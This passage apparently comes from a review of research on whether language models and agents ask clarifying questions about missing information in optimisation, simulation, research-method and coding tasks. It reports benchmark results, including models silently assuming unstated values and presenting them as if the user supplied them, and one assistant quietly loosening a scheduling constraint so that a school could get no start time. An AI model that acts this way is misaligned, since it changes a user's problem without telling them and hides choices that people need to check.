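Its measure of importance also differs from the value of information. If the factory pays a fixed rent, changing the rent changes the total cost by the same amount, so the rent looks important. But the best production plan is the same at any rent, so asking about the rent helps a manager who needs the total cost but not one who wants only the plan.

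### What SAILOR recovered

The team masked 1,732 problems from seven existing collections, using GPT-5.2 to write the briefs, and dropped nine because translation or solving failed. A simulated user held the original numbers. The table shows how often the optimal cost or profit was within 0.01% of the correct figure, first with the model's initial guesses and then after questions to the simulated user.

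| Collection | Problems at the start | Initial guesses | After questions | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 178 | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 652 | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 228 | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 403 | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 42 | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 18 | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 211 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

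The improvement is large on every collection, and the simpler ones took fewer than two questions on average. The second column of percentages also includes the optional step in which the model revises its remaining guesses, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement. A matching total also does not prove that SAILOR recovered the intended plan, since different numbers can produce the same total.

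Ranking questions by their effect on the solver's result brought no clear benefit. The average across the seven collections was 66.4% with ranking and 66.1% without it. Removing ranking lowered scores on four collections and raised them on three, including ComplexLP, which rose to 30.8%. Sadeghi and colleagues turned it off by default in their released software.

The ranking had little chance to help in this experiment because most problems needed only one or two questions and the system could ask up to 30. Order matters most when a system must stop before it has asked everything, so a good ranking might help more when a user is willing to answer only one question about the factory.

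The choice of translator made a much bigger difference. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the older and weaker GPT-4o mini lowered agreement by 27.8 to 54.8 percentage points, to 44.4% on NL4LP, 22.2% on ComplexOR and 9.5% on IndustryOR. SAILOR can replace a wrong number in the program, but it can't repair a wrong constraint or objective.

Translation may also explain much of the poor result on ComplexLP, whose problems contain 8.4 numbers on average and up to 87. The system solved only 46.0% of them even when the descriptions included every number, compared with 27.0% when it started from masked descriptions and asked questions. The team warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but says the gap is a reason not to present asking questions as better than having a complete specification. After questions, 53.1% of the results came within 5% of the correct figure, so some of the failures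 were near misses.

The results may also depend on how the team made the briefs. They masked the numbers that most affected the solver's result, using much the same signals that SAILOR later uses to rank its questions. They describe this as circular and say it favours their method. It may also have hidden one benefit of the ranking, which is sparing the user trivial questions, because the trivial numbers were never missing.

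The simulated user was also unusually helpful, giving the exact value even when SAILOR asked only whether a number was above a threshold. A manager who knew the overtime wage only roughly could not have resolved the uncertainty in one reply. With only yes-or-no replies, it would take about 14 questions, each halving the remaining range, to narrow the starting range to a width of 1% of the original guess.

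SAILOR also has nothing to flag when a rule is missing. If the factory's brief had not mentioned penalties for late delivery, the program might have contained no penalty, and so no guessed number to flag. SAILOR could then have settled every number it had flagged and stopped, with late deliveries costing nothing.

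## Can models notice missing objectives, constraints and physical assumptions?

Since SAILOR's search for guessed numbers cannot reveal a missing rule, a model has to notice that kind of gap from the brief itself.

### Hidden rules in optimisation tasks

Ge and colleagues' OR-Clarify tasks test whether models can do this. Each of the 100 cases hides one to five facts, for a total of 178. The team then graded each hidden fact by how much its absence matters. They labelled 75 as blocking because these can change the problem itself, as the courier's return does. Another 83 are substantive, such as whether a factory pays a penalty for unmet demand. The other 20 are secondary, such as whether a vehicle's schedule can run past midnight.

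The blocking and substantive facts are called "core" facts, and 94 of the cases contain at least one. A run succeeds if the model asks about every core fact in the case before it declares itself ready to write the mathematical problem. The model has up to 20 turns.

The team ran four off-the-shelf models five times on each case. The table shows results for a multiple-choice format, in which the model suggests three answers to each question and the simulated user picks one or writes a correction.

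| Model | Runs that recovered all core facts | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.4% | 2.0 | 0.71 |

Opus also scored 58.3% when it asked questions in its own words. Each case has 1.8 hidden facts on average, so Opus silently assumed about a quarter of them and DeepSeek well over a third.

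All four models stopped long before they ran out of turns, and those that asked more questions recovered more. But prompting DeepSeek to continue helped only slightly. With a second reviewer that could reject its decision to stop, it asked 5.6 free-form questions per run instead of 3.2, and its success rate rose from 47.2% to 49.4%. Most of the extra questions must have missed the hidden core facts.

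### Keeping a list of gaps

Ge and colleagues then tried to improve what the model asks about. Their method, InterOPT, makes the model keep a list of gaps throughout the conversation. Each turn has up to five steps:

1. The model rereads the brief and the conversation and adds up to three gaps to the list. It looks for unclear objectives, decisions, constraints, time limits and relationships, and for rules that could be either strict or flexible.
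2. It decides whether to ask another question or declare itself ready.
3. If it decides to ask, it writes three candidate questions, each about a gap on the list that it has not yet asked about.
4. The same model, with different instructions, picks one of the three. It gives priority to questions that could change the objective, then to those that could change the constraints.
5. The program marks that gap as "asked" and adds the user's reply to the conversation.

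For the courier, the list might include whether the route must return to the depot and whether the delivery windows are strict. If the model asks about the windows first, it can see from the list that the return is still unresolved.

The list does not control when the model stops, so the model can declare itself ready while some gaps remain open. The program also takes a gap off the list of open ones once the model has asked about it, even if the answer doesn't resolve it, as when the shop owner gives a vague reply about the delivery windows.

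The next table compares methods that all use DeepSeek V4 Pro. GATE is a general method for asking people informative questions about their preferences, and ORPilot is an optimisation assistant that starts with an interview. The team adapted both for this test and left out the parts of ORPilot that collect data and write code.

| Format | Method | Recovered all core facts | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
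| Multiple choice | No added method | 50.6% | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 10.0 |
| Free-form | No added method | 47.2% | 3.2 |
| Free-form | InterOPT | 53.8% | 4.8 |
| Free-form | GATE | 56.0% | 4.8 |
| Free-form | ORPilot | 58.3% | 4.9 |

With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT raised recovery by about 17 percentage points but asked four times as many questions. Over 500 runs, it recovered 156 more hidden facts and asked about 3,840 more questions, or roughly 25 extra questions for each extra fact. Some of those questions may have been about real gaps that earned no credit in the test because they were not among the hidden facts.

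A simpler version kept much of the benefit with far fewer questions. The model wrote its question straight from the list, without candidates to choose from, and recovered all core facts in 61.5% of multiple-choice runs with 4.9 questions. A busy shop owner may prefer that to answering ten questions for another six points.

InterOPT trailed both GATE and ORPilot in free-form dialogue, although differences of two to five points over 94 cases could be due to chance. Its main fault was stopping too early. It declared itself ready in nearly every run, and the judge considered this premature in 40.6% of them.

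It is unclear why the same model asked twice as many questions when it also had to write answer options. The simpler version asked fewer questions with multiple choice (4.9) than in free-form dialogue (9.5). When the model stops asking seems to depend heavily on how the instructions are arranged, so it is hard to predict how either version would behave in another setting.

### Missing assumptions in scientific simulations

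A brief for a scientific simulation can leave out part of the physics. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, use the example of a fluid flowing past a cylinder. The pattern of the flow depends on the Reynolds number

Re = U·D / ν

where U is the speed of the fluid, D is the cylinder's diameter and ν measures how viscous the fluid is. At a Reynolds number of 20, the flow behind the cylinder is steady. At 100, swirls break away from alternate sides. If the brief omits the number and the model picks one, the simulation will run either way, but it may show the wrong kind of flow.

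The benchmark defines a scientific task as a list of nine parts. The cylinder shows what each might contain.

| Part of the task | In the cylinder's case |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the force on the cylinder |
| Geometry | The cylinder's diameter and the size of the region around it |
| Governing physics | Equations for smooth or turbulent flow |
| Material properties | The fluid's density and viscosity |
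| Boundary conditions | The speed at which fluid enters the region |
| Initial conditions | How the fluid is moving at the start |
| Numerical settings | The fineness of the grid and the length of each time step |
| Requested outputs | A graph of the force over time |
| Tool settings | Options for the simulation software |

The researchers started with complete tasks from textbooks and existing collections in four fields: fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat change across space and time. They edited each task by hand, removing information in 570 cases and adding contradictions in another 572. One case can have up to ten of these faults.

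The tested model asks one question per turn and writes a final specification within 11 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers from the complete task. If the task doesn't contain the answer, the simulated user tells the model to make a reasonable assumption. The test covers only the specification, so nobody runs the simulation.

A model can reach a correct specification without asking, so the benchmark has two scores. For each case, let

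- R be 1 if the specification resolves every fault;
- I be 1 if it preserves the task the user intended;
- G be 1 if the model clarified every fault with the user.

Each is 0 otherwise. The final resolution rate is the average of R·I and counts every correct specification. The conversation-grounded resolution rate is the average of R·I·G and counts only the correct specifications that the model reached by asking.

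GPT-5.2 did best of five models on missing information, with a conversation-grounded rate of 52.7%. The detailed results show that this rate covers all four fields, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result for fluid mechanics. The best score in fluid mechanics was 29.8%, compared with 68.5% in materials science and 72.1% for partial differential equations. The overall figure appears to give each field equal weight, although two-thirds of the cases come from fluid and solid mechanics, the two fields with the lowest top scores.

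The scoring is strict, since a case fails if the model overlooks even one missing fact. In fluid mechanics, GPT-5.2 still raised about 66% of the missing facts on average. But a user who supplied only two-thirds of them could get the wrong flow, because a simulation needs all the relevant physics.

Faults in numerical settings were among the hardest to fix. The models' final specifications correctly resolved only about 10% to 21% of them, even counting lucky guesses. A model may treat such settings as choices it can make itself. But if the time step is too long, the simulation may not show the swirls behind the cylinder at all.

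The models ranked differently on cases with contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 82.7% of these through conversation, compared with 56.0% for GPT-5.2, but it resolved only 41.7% of cases with missing information. Contradictions may be easier to find because both conflicting statements are in the text.

### Why a correct guess can still cause trouble

Every model produced some correct specifications without clarifying all the faults. Averaged over models and fields, the final resolution rate exceeded the conversation-grounded rate by 8.2 percentage points for missing information and 14.7 for contradictions. In the most extreme result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 31.5% of the contradictory tasks on partial differential equations without raising any contradictions with the user.

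Even a correct guess can be a problem, because only the researchers, who have the complete task, know that it is correct. Suppose the user wants a Reynolds number of 100 and the model writes 100 without asking. The specification lists that value beside the ones the user supplied, without marking it as the model's choice. A user who wanted 20 would receive a specification that looks just as finished, and would have no particular reason to check that line.

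A silent assumption also makes the work harder to repeat. A colleague who starts with the same brief might get 200 from another model, or from the same model a week later. The two simulations would disagree, and neither researcher would have a record of who chose the value or why. Somasekharan and colleagues therefore treat silent assumptions as a risk to reproducibility even when the final specification is right. Declaring the assumption, as Stoica and colleagues recommend, would also leave that record.

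The exact size of the gap between the two rates is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the conversations. In a sample of 80, it agreed with a human rater 87.5% of the time about whether the specification was correct, but only 71.2% of the time about whether the model had reached it through conversation. Changing the simulated user or rewording the instructions did not remove the gap.

### Finding a gap and wording the question

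A model may ask the wrong question because it failed to find the gap, or because it found the gap but worded the question badly. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests these two abilities separately on descriptions of research methods, mostly in machine learning. The model must decide whether a programmer could build the intended method from the description and, if not, obtain what is missing.

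Of the 660 descriptions, 163 have real gaps that other people found when they tried to reproduce a paper or use its code. The other 497 have artificial gaps, each made by altering one detail in a complete description. Each description has one main gap with a documented resolution. The gaps include omissions, ambiguities and contradictions. Ambiguities are the most common type of real gap, while the artificial gaps are most often omitted steps of the method.

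GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models tested. In the clearest comparison, it was given the same real cases twice and asked to write a question, or an instruction to look something up, that would resolve the gap in the description. It succeeded 13.6% of the time when given only the description and 80.6% of the time when also told what the gap was. It rarely made unsupported assumptions in either condition, so its main difficulty was finding the gap.

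Even when shown the gap, the model sometimes asked for too little information. One description left unclear how a forecasting program should take in outside variables. The model asked which of two inputs should receive them. It didn't ask about a setting that may have to change if they go into the first, so even a full answer could have left the programmer stuck.

In a separate test, models had to identify the gap and assign it a broad and a narrow category. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three right in only 9.6% of the real cases. This understates how well it finds gaps, because a correct description with the wrong category counts as a failure. It found 16.0% of the real gaps when the categories were ignored.

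The team also tried 50 real cases without asking for categories, and human judges accepted 40% of the answers. The 16.0% already ignores categories, so stricter scoring of categories cannot explain the whole difference. Having to choose categories may have distracted the model, or the human judges may have been more lenient than the language model that scored the main test. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed most of the gaps, and people who tried the same 50 cases did substantially better.

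When the model was wrong, it usually raised a specific but different concern. One description of an image-recognition system omitted the final layer, which produces 65 scores for each cell of a grid. The model asked instead whether "8 × 8 cell grid" meant cells of 8 by 8 pixels or a grid with 8 cells on each side. The question was reasonable, but answering it would not reveal the missing layer.

Small omissions were the hardest to find. GPT-5.6 Sol found 34% of the real gaps in which a whole component was missing or undefined, but only 9% of those that concerned a single operation or wording. For example, one description left out a function that the method applies to its scores before turning them into weights. The formula is still mathematically valid without it, and the model judged the description ready to implement. Overall, it judged 31% of the incomplete descriptions ready and rejected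 34% of the complete ones.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much the missing detail affects the resulting program. For 20 artificial gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code from two specifications, one it had produced from the incomplete description and one it had produced after being told the gap and its resolution.

| Result | Without the resolution | With the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 70% | 95% |
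| The code passes all the tests | 45% | 85% |
| The code implements the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

The second column is the best case, because the researchers supplied the right answer. Without that answer, as the first column shows, more than half of the programs that ran implemented something other than the intended method, so a program that runs is weak evidence that nothing was missing from the description.

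### Wishes that appear after a first solution

In all these tests, the missing fact exists somewhere and a good enough question can recover it. But people may also have wishes that they don't think of until they see a proposed solution. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) study this in *Let's Have a Conversation*, using a simplified version of the real problem of setting school start times in San Francisco. Each of ten schools must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. Spreading pupils across the three times reduces the number of buses the district needs, but changing schools' start times disrupts families.

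GPT-4.1 plays 436 different users, such as parents and head teachers. Each has a hidden formula for how good a schedule is:

U = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃

Here f₁ rates the start time of the user's own school as 0, ½ or 1. If the number of pupils starting at the busiest time is below the user's limit, f₂ is 1. If the average change from current times is below the user's limit for that change, f₃ is 1. The weights add up to 1 and vary between users. The simulated user must talk like a person, so it might complain about early mornings but cannot state the formula.

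Another copy of GPT-4.1 acts as the assistant and uses optimisation software to find schedules. The table shows how often the user got a schedule with the highest possible value of U.

| Interaction | Reached the best value |
|---|---|
| None (the default schedule) | 8.3% |
| One message from the user | 16.7% |
| One message, with instructions to share everything | 26.3% |
| A conversation | 65.1% |

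In a typical case, a user asks for a later start at one school, and the assistant produces a schedule that grants the request but puts too many pupils in one time slot. The user left the objective of avoiding crowding out of the first message and mentions it only after seeing the draft. Drossman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of conversation comes from users discovering objectives in this way, since telling them to share everything at the start closed little of the gap.

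That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. The simulated users had the whole formula in their instructions from the start, so they were only pretending to discover it. Half of them also had instructions to avoid numbers, even when they were supposed to share everything. Among the other half, who could state exact limits, a single full message led to the best value 33.5% of the time, while a conversation did so 73.4% of the time.

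A conversation also gives the assistant several attempts, and the simulated user has a tool that reports when a schedule has the highest possible value. A real parent who dislikes a schedule can't know that a better one exists. Among simulated users who avoided numbers, 69.7% reached the best value when the tool also reported which wishes a schedule met, compared with 44.0% when it reported only whether the schedule was the best.

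Ge and colleagues adapted this assistant's conversational style to OR-Clarify, without the software or any draft solutions. The adapted version recovered all core facts in 48.9% of free-form runs, barely more than the 47.2% for DeepSeek with no added method. The tasks and models differ, but the result suggests that the conversational style does little by itself and that much of the benefit comes from having a schedule to react to.

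A draft helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. In one conversation, an assistant that wrote its own optimisation code offered to leave some schools without a start time, to show how tight the constraints were. The simulated head teacher had no way to judge this and agreed. Let x(s, t) be 1 if school s starts at time t and 0 otherwise. The original rule for every school was

x(s, 7:50) + x(s, 8:40) + x(s, 9:30) = 1

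For one school, the assistant replaced "= 1" with "≤ 1". The program still ran, but the edit had changed the problem by allowing the software to give that school no start time.

The assistant in the main test could not make this mistake, because it could change the problem only through four fixed operations, such as setting a school's time or limiting the average change. It reached the best value in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the assistant that wrote code. The main assistant did no better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1, reaching the best value in 63.3% of conversations.

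When the same head teacher asked the main assistant for a 9:30 start and less disruption across the district, the software found no schedule with an average change below 16 minutes. The assistant reported this and asked whether to accept more disruption or try 8:40. The head teacher had not said whether the start time or the disruption mattered more, and now had to decide.

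## Do clarifying questions help agents finish the job?

An agent may act on its assumptions before anyone sees them, whereas the head teacher could reject a schedule before any school used it. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to plan the courier's day and make all the arrangements, and the agent assumes without asking that the courier returns to the depot. It plans a round trip, hires a van until the evening, reserves a parking space at the depot and emails every customer a delivery time. If the courier was meant to finish at the last address, the owner has to change the route, the van hire and the parking, and the customers need a second email because the first can't be recalled.

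Working in steps also lets an agent find some missing facts by itself, because it can read files, run programs and see what fails. It needs to ask only about the rest, but it may do a lot of work before it discovers what it needs to ask.

### Bug reports cut down to a summary

Much of the evidence comes from software repair. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real reports of faults and missing features in open-source Python projects, with tests that check each fix. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, had GPT-4o shorten every report to a summary that conveys the general problem but leaves out the details needed to solve it. Agents then worked under three conditions:

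- with the full report and no chance to ask questions;
- with the summary and no chance to ask questions;
- with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report.

In the last condition, the researchers used the prompt to tell the agent that details were missing and that it should ask for them, because agents otherwise rarely asked. Qwen 3 Coder did not follow even that instruction until they added a compulsory step for asking questions.

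The table gives approximate results after clarifying questions. It also shows how well each model distinguished full reports from summaries in a separate test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Fixed after asking | Compared with its rate on full reports | Told full reports from summaries (best prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% as high | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 50% |
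| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% as high | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27% | up to 80% as high | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% as high | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% as high | 52% |

The rates for Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder follow from the paper's breakdown of results by the information each agent obtained. Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures, 41.8% for Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder. Sonnet 4's 62% implies that it fixed about 69% of the full reports.

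All six models succeeded more often when they could ask questions, by up to 74% over the summary alone, but none did as well as with the full report. Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first, then asked about four questions on how the program should behave, which the person reporting a fault can probably answer. DeepSeek-V2 tended to ask about details of the code right away, and the user often didn't have the answer. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions on average, but often searched for files again even when the user had told it which ones to change.

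Some agents succeeded by guessing. When one summary concerned dates with two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled what internet standards say about them and chose the right rule without asking. The reports and their fixes are public, so a model may also have seen the solution during training. Successes of either kind make the missing information look less important than it would be in a private project.

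In the test of whether agents notice missing information, each agent received either a full report or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical, Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 3% of the full reports. With a neutral prompt, it missed 44% of the summaries. Llama asked about nearly all the reports and summaries when encouraged, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. Only questions in the first three turns counted, so an agent that explored for longer before asking was recorded as missing the gap.

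Even incomplete real reports tend to contain more error messages, code and steps to reproduce the fault than these summaries do. Gaps in the summaries should therefore be easier to notice than gaps in ordinary work, and answers about them should be more useful.

### Leaving the search for gaps to a second agent

A model that programs well doesn't necessarily ask good clarifying questions. *ClarEval* tests models' ability to clarify on 2,250 briefs made from 750 short programming problems. In one, the task is to write code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order, whereas CodeLlama 70B sorted the items by ID in ascending order without asking. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on two studies of coding agents, reports only a weak correlation (0.32) between the models' single-turn and conversational results.

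The article also covers *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), in which one agent explores and edits the code while another reads the record of that work and looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair fixed 69.4% of the issues in a version of SWE-bench Verified with shortened reports. A single agent that could also ask questions fixed 61.2%. According to the article, the same model fixed 54.8% without questions and 70.4% from the full reports, so the pair came within one percentage point of the full-report result. Kimi K2.6 also fixed 69.4% as a pair, compared with 61.6% as a single agent and 72.8% from the full reports.

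The Claude pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks, about three each time. On the other 156, it succeeded on one fewer task than an agent that could not ask. All of the improvement therefore came from the 344 tasks where it asked questions, and the figures imply that success on those rose from about 44% to 66%. Kimi asked questions on 87% of the tasks, nearly nine each time, and had the same overall success rate.

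The pair also asked earlier, with about 85% of its questions coming in the early and middle stages. The single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late, when an answer was more likely to require undoing work.

This method may work less well on small tasks. *CONTRA* (2026) tested it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ClarifyCodeBench, where each task is a single function, and reports that it often missed necessary questions. A short function requires little exploration, so a second agent has little to read. *CONTRA* instead proposes gathering many possible questions, then filtering out those that don't matter. With a limit of five questions, this approach gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models.

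### Finding out which omissions matter

A shortened bug report lacks many facts at once, so it is hard to tell which missing fact caused a failure. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove one or two facts at a time from longer tasks and run agents on the results. The tasks come from MCP-Atlas, where agents combine outside tools and data services; TheAgentCompany, a simulated office; and SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. They kept tasks that leading models could complete with full instructions or, for TheAgentCompany, tasks that the models could at least half complete.

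The procedure has four steps:

1. **Split.** Gemini 3 Flash divides the instructions into single facts. It labels each one as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (how to do it), an input (where the data are) or context (background such as jargon and business rules).
2. **Rank.** It rates how badly a wrong value would damage the task and how easily an agent could work out the right one, each as 0, ½ or 1. The priority of a fact is damage × (1 − ease of guessing). The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − ½) = ½, because the agent may find it by listing the folder.
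3. **Remove.** The model deletes one or two facts and repairs the grammar.
4. **Run.** Agents attempt each brief several times with nobody to ask, and the researchers record which parts of the task they completed.

The label then depends on how many attempts succeed. An omission is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if only some succeed, and benign if they all succeed. When every attempt fails in the same way, the deletion may have created a different task with nothing missing. For example, a request for users in a certain age range becomes a valid request for all users if the model deletes the range. A language model checks for such cases, and the team discards them.

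The final collection has 285 briefs, in proportions the researchers chose: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Before that selection, the office tasks had produced 233 briefs, of which 146 were outcome-critical and only 15 benign. Even that ratio doesn't measure how often a forgotten detail ruins a real job, because it comes from a procedure designed to find damaging omissions.

Some deletions left strong hints. In one office task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The brief omits the calculation but still specifies a spreadsheet with a column called "Total Earnings".

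### What access to a user gains and costs

Pu and colleagues gave the agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user, who answers only about the removed facts and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. The share of the lost performance that the questions recover is

(score with questions − score on the brief) / (score with full instructions − score on the brief)

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all the tasks when given full instructions. It completed 47% when given only the briefs and 78% when it could also ask clarifying questions. Asking therefore recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points lost, or 58%. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

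| Model | Full instructions | Brief | Brief with a user | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% |

Three of the models scored 100% because the team kept only tasks that those models had completed at least once in three attempts. They might score slightly lower on new attempts with full instructions, which would make the true loss a little smaller.

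Almost all the benefit of asking came from outcome-critical omissions, where Opus's completion rate rose from 14% to 70%. On divergent omissions, it rose only from 73% to 77%. Briefs with two missing facts were harder than those with one when the agent couldn't ask. When it could, Opus completed 81% of the briefs with two missing facts and 74% of those with one, perhaps because two gaps are easier to notice.

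Agents asked much less during software repairs, and access to a user makes little difference for a model that seldom asks. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking clarifying questions, but over 300 runs each, GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions and Sonnet 186. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of the runs where it asked questions. The most common fault across all the models was putting several questions into one.

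The team also varied what it told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time and measured how much of each task the model completed. When told nothing about the user's time, the model asked 186 questions, which raised this partial score by 23.3 points. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Compared with the first condition, the 80 extra questions added only about two points, so a user with other work could reasonably prefer the agent to skip them.

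### Why the share recovered varies

By the same calculation, the pair of Claude agents in *Ask or Assume?* recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 points lost, or 94%, and the single agent recovered 41%. CLARITI, which was trained to ask questions, recovered 75% on incomplete bug reports. The studies differ in tasks, models and scoring, so figures from different studies can't be used to rank the methods, but the 94% and 41% can be compared because they come from one study that used the same model and reports for both.

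The 89% for Sonnet 4 in AMBIG-SWE can't be compared with the 58% for Opus 4.5 in LHAW, because the first is a share of the result with full information and the second is a share of the loss recovered. By the first measure, Opus 4.5 would score 78%. The simulated user in AMBIG-SWE also knew which files to change, which the full report doesn't necessarily include. The share of the loss recovered can't be calculated for LHAW's other two collections, because some tasks have more briefs than others, so the averages for briefs and full tasks cover different mixes of tasks.

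Agents do far worse when they can't guess or look up what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on tasks with human-checked obstacles such as missing information. According to Scale Labs, which published the benchmark, leading models score 75% to 89% with full information and 4% to 24% when they have to detect the gaps. A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), reports 80% to 90% with full information and about 30% at best with partial information and a person to ask, apparently counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Without a score for agents that have nobody to ask, the share of the drop from full information that asking recovers is unknown, but most of the drop remains.

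### Building software from one line

Someone who wants a new program often starts with a request that contains much less information than a bug report. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests on 341 games, small apps and websites. The opening request averages 13 tokens, roughly ten words, while the full requirements document lists 193 requirements on average. The model questions a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then writes its own version of the document.

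GPT-5.6 Sol plays one of three types of user, modelled on records of real developers working with coding agents. The first is an expert who gives precise answers and keeps the same goals, the second stays vague, and the third changes the requirements along the way. A judge scores each document by giving each requirement 1 if the document covers it, 0 if it omits it and −1 if it contradicts it, then averaging the results.

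Across six models, asking questions raised this average from 0.21 to 0.49. Documents written after talking to the expert user scored about 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the vague user and 0.44 for the user who changed their mind. GPT-5.6 Sol adapted most to the user, stopping after two or three rounds with the expert but continuing for 14 or 15 with the vague user. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with every user.

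GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents, scoring 0.73, although its questions settled an average of only 0.65 requirements each. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled 1.70 per question, but its documents scored 0.36. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model must also combine the answers well. This seems right, but the per-question average also falls when a model keeps asking a vague user, because more of its questions yield nothing. The document score also counts requirements that the model guessed. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage here too, because the same model played the user.

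The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the programs, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Type of software | From the opening request | From a document written without questions | From a document written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Writing down requirements before coding helped, even though the model had to invent the missing ones. This step accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total improvement for games and less than a fifth for small apps. If the team had compared only the opening request with the clarified document, they would have attributed all of this gain to the questions. They didn't build programs from the full reference documents, so these results can't show how much of the loss remained after clarification.

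### The software around the model

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with and without their makers' harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. A harness is the software that gives a model files and tools and carries out its commands. In the harness, both models asked more productive questions but wrote worse documents. With the expert user, the document score fell by 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for Opus 5. The researchers suggest using the model alone for the document and the harness for the programming, because instructions designed for coding may interfere with writing requirements.

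AM-Bench tests a wider range of model and harness combinations. Huang and colleagues ran two GPT-5.6 models (Luna and Sol), two DeepSeek V4 models (Flash and Pro) and GLM-5.3 in four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. They gave each of the 20 combinations 48 tasks in seven versions, one complete and six with something missing or ambiguous, and repeated every run three times.

The same change of harness could raise one model's success and lower another's. How often agents asked questions, and how much those questions might have helped, varied more between harnesses than between models. A model that a company picks from tests in one harness may therefore ask many more or far fewer questions in another.

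Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking from runs on the complete tasks. For example, if a model and harness succeed in two of three runs on a complete task, any run on an incomplete version counts as two-thirds of a success when they ask a question. This assumes that one question would recover all the missing information, which is optimistic when an agent asks about only one of several gaps.

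Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous wording did, for goals, context and constraints. LHAW found the opposite in its office tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash completed 30% of briefs when a fact was deleted but only 19% when vague words such as "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording encourages agents to make confident wrong guesses, while they may notice that a deleted fact is missing. The two studies wrote their briefs differently and tested different models, so neither pattern is safe to generalise.

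### Limits that nobody stated

In AM-Bench, the type of missing information determined how the agents failed. Unclear or missing goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask questions. Gaps in context made agents process about 67,000 more tokens per run without improving success, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible sources of data. Gaps in constraints lowered completion by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed all the intended rules fell by 73 points.

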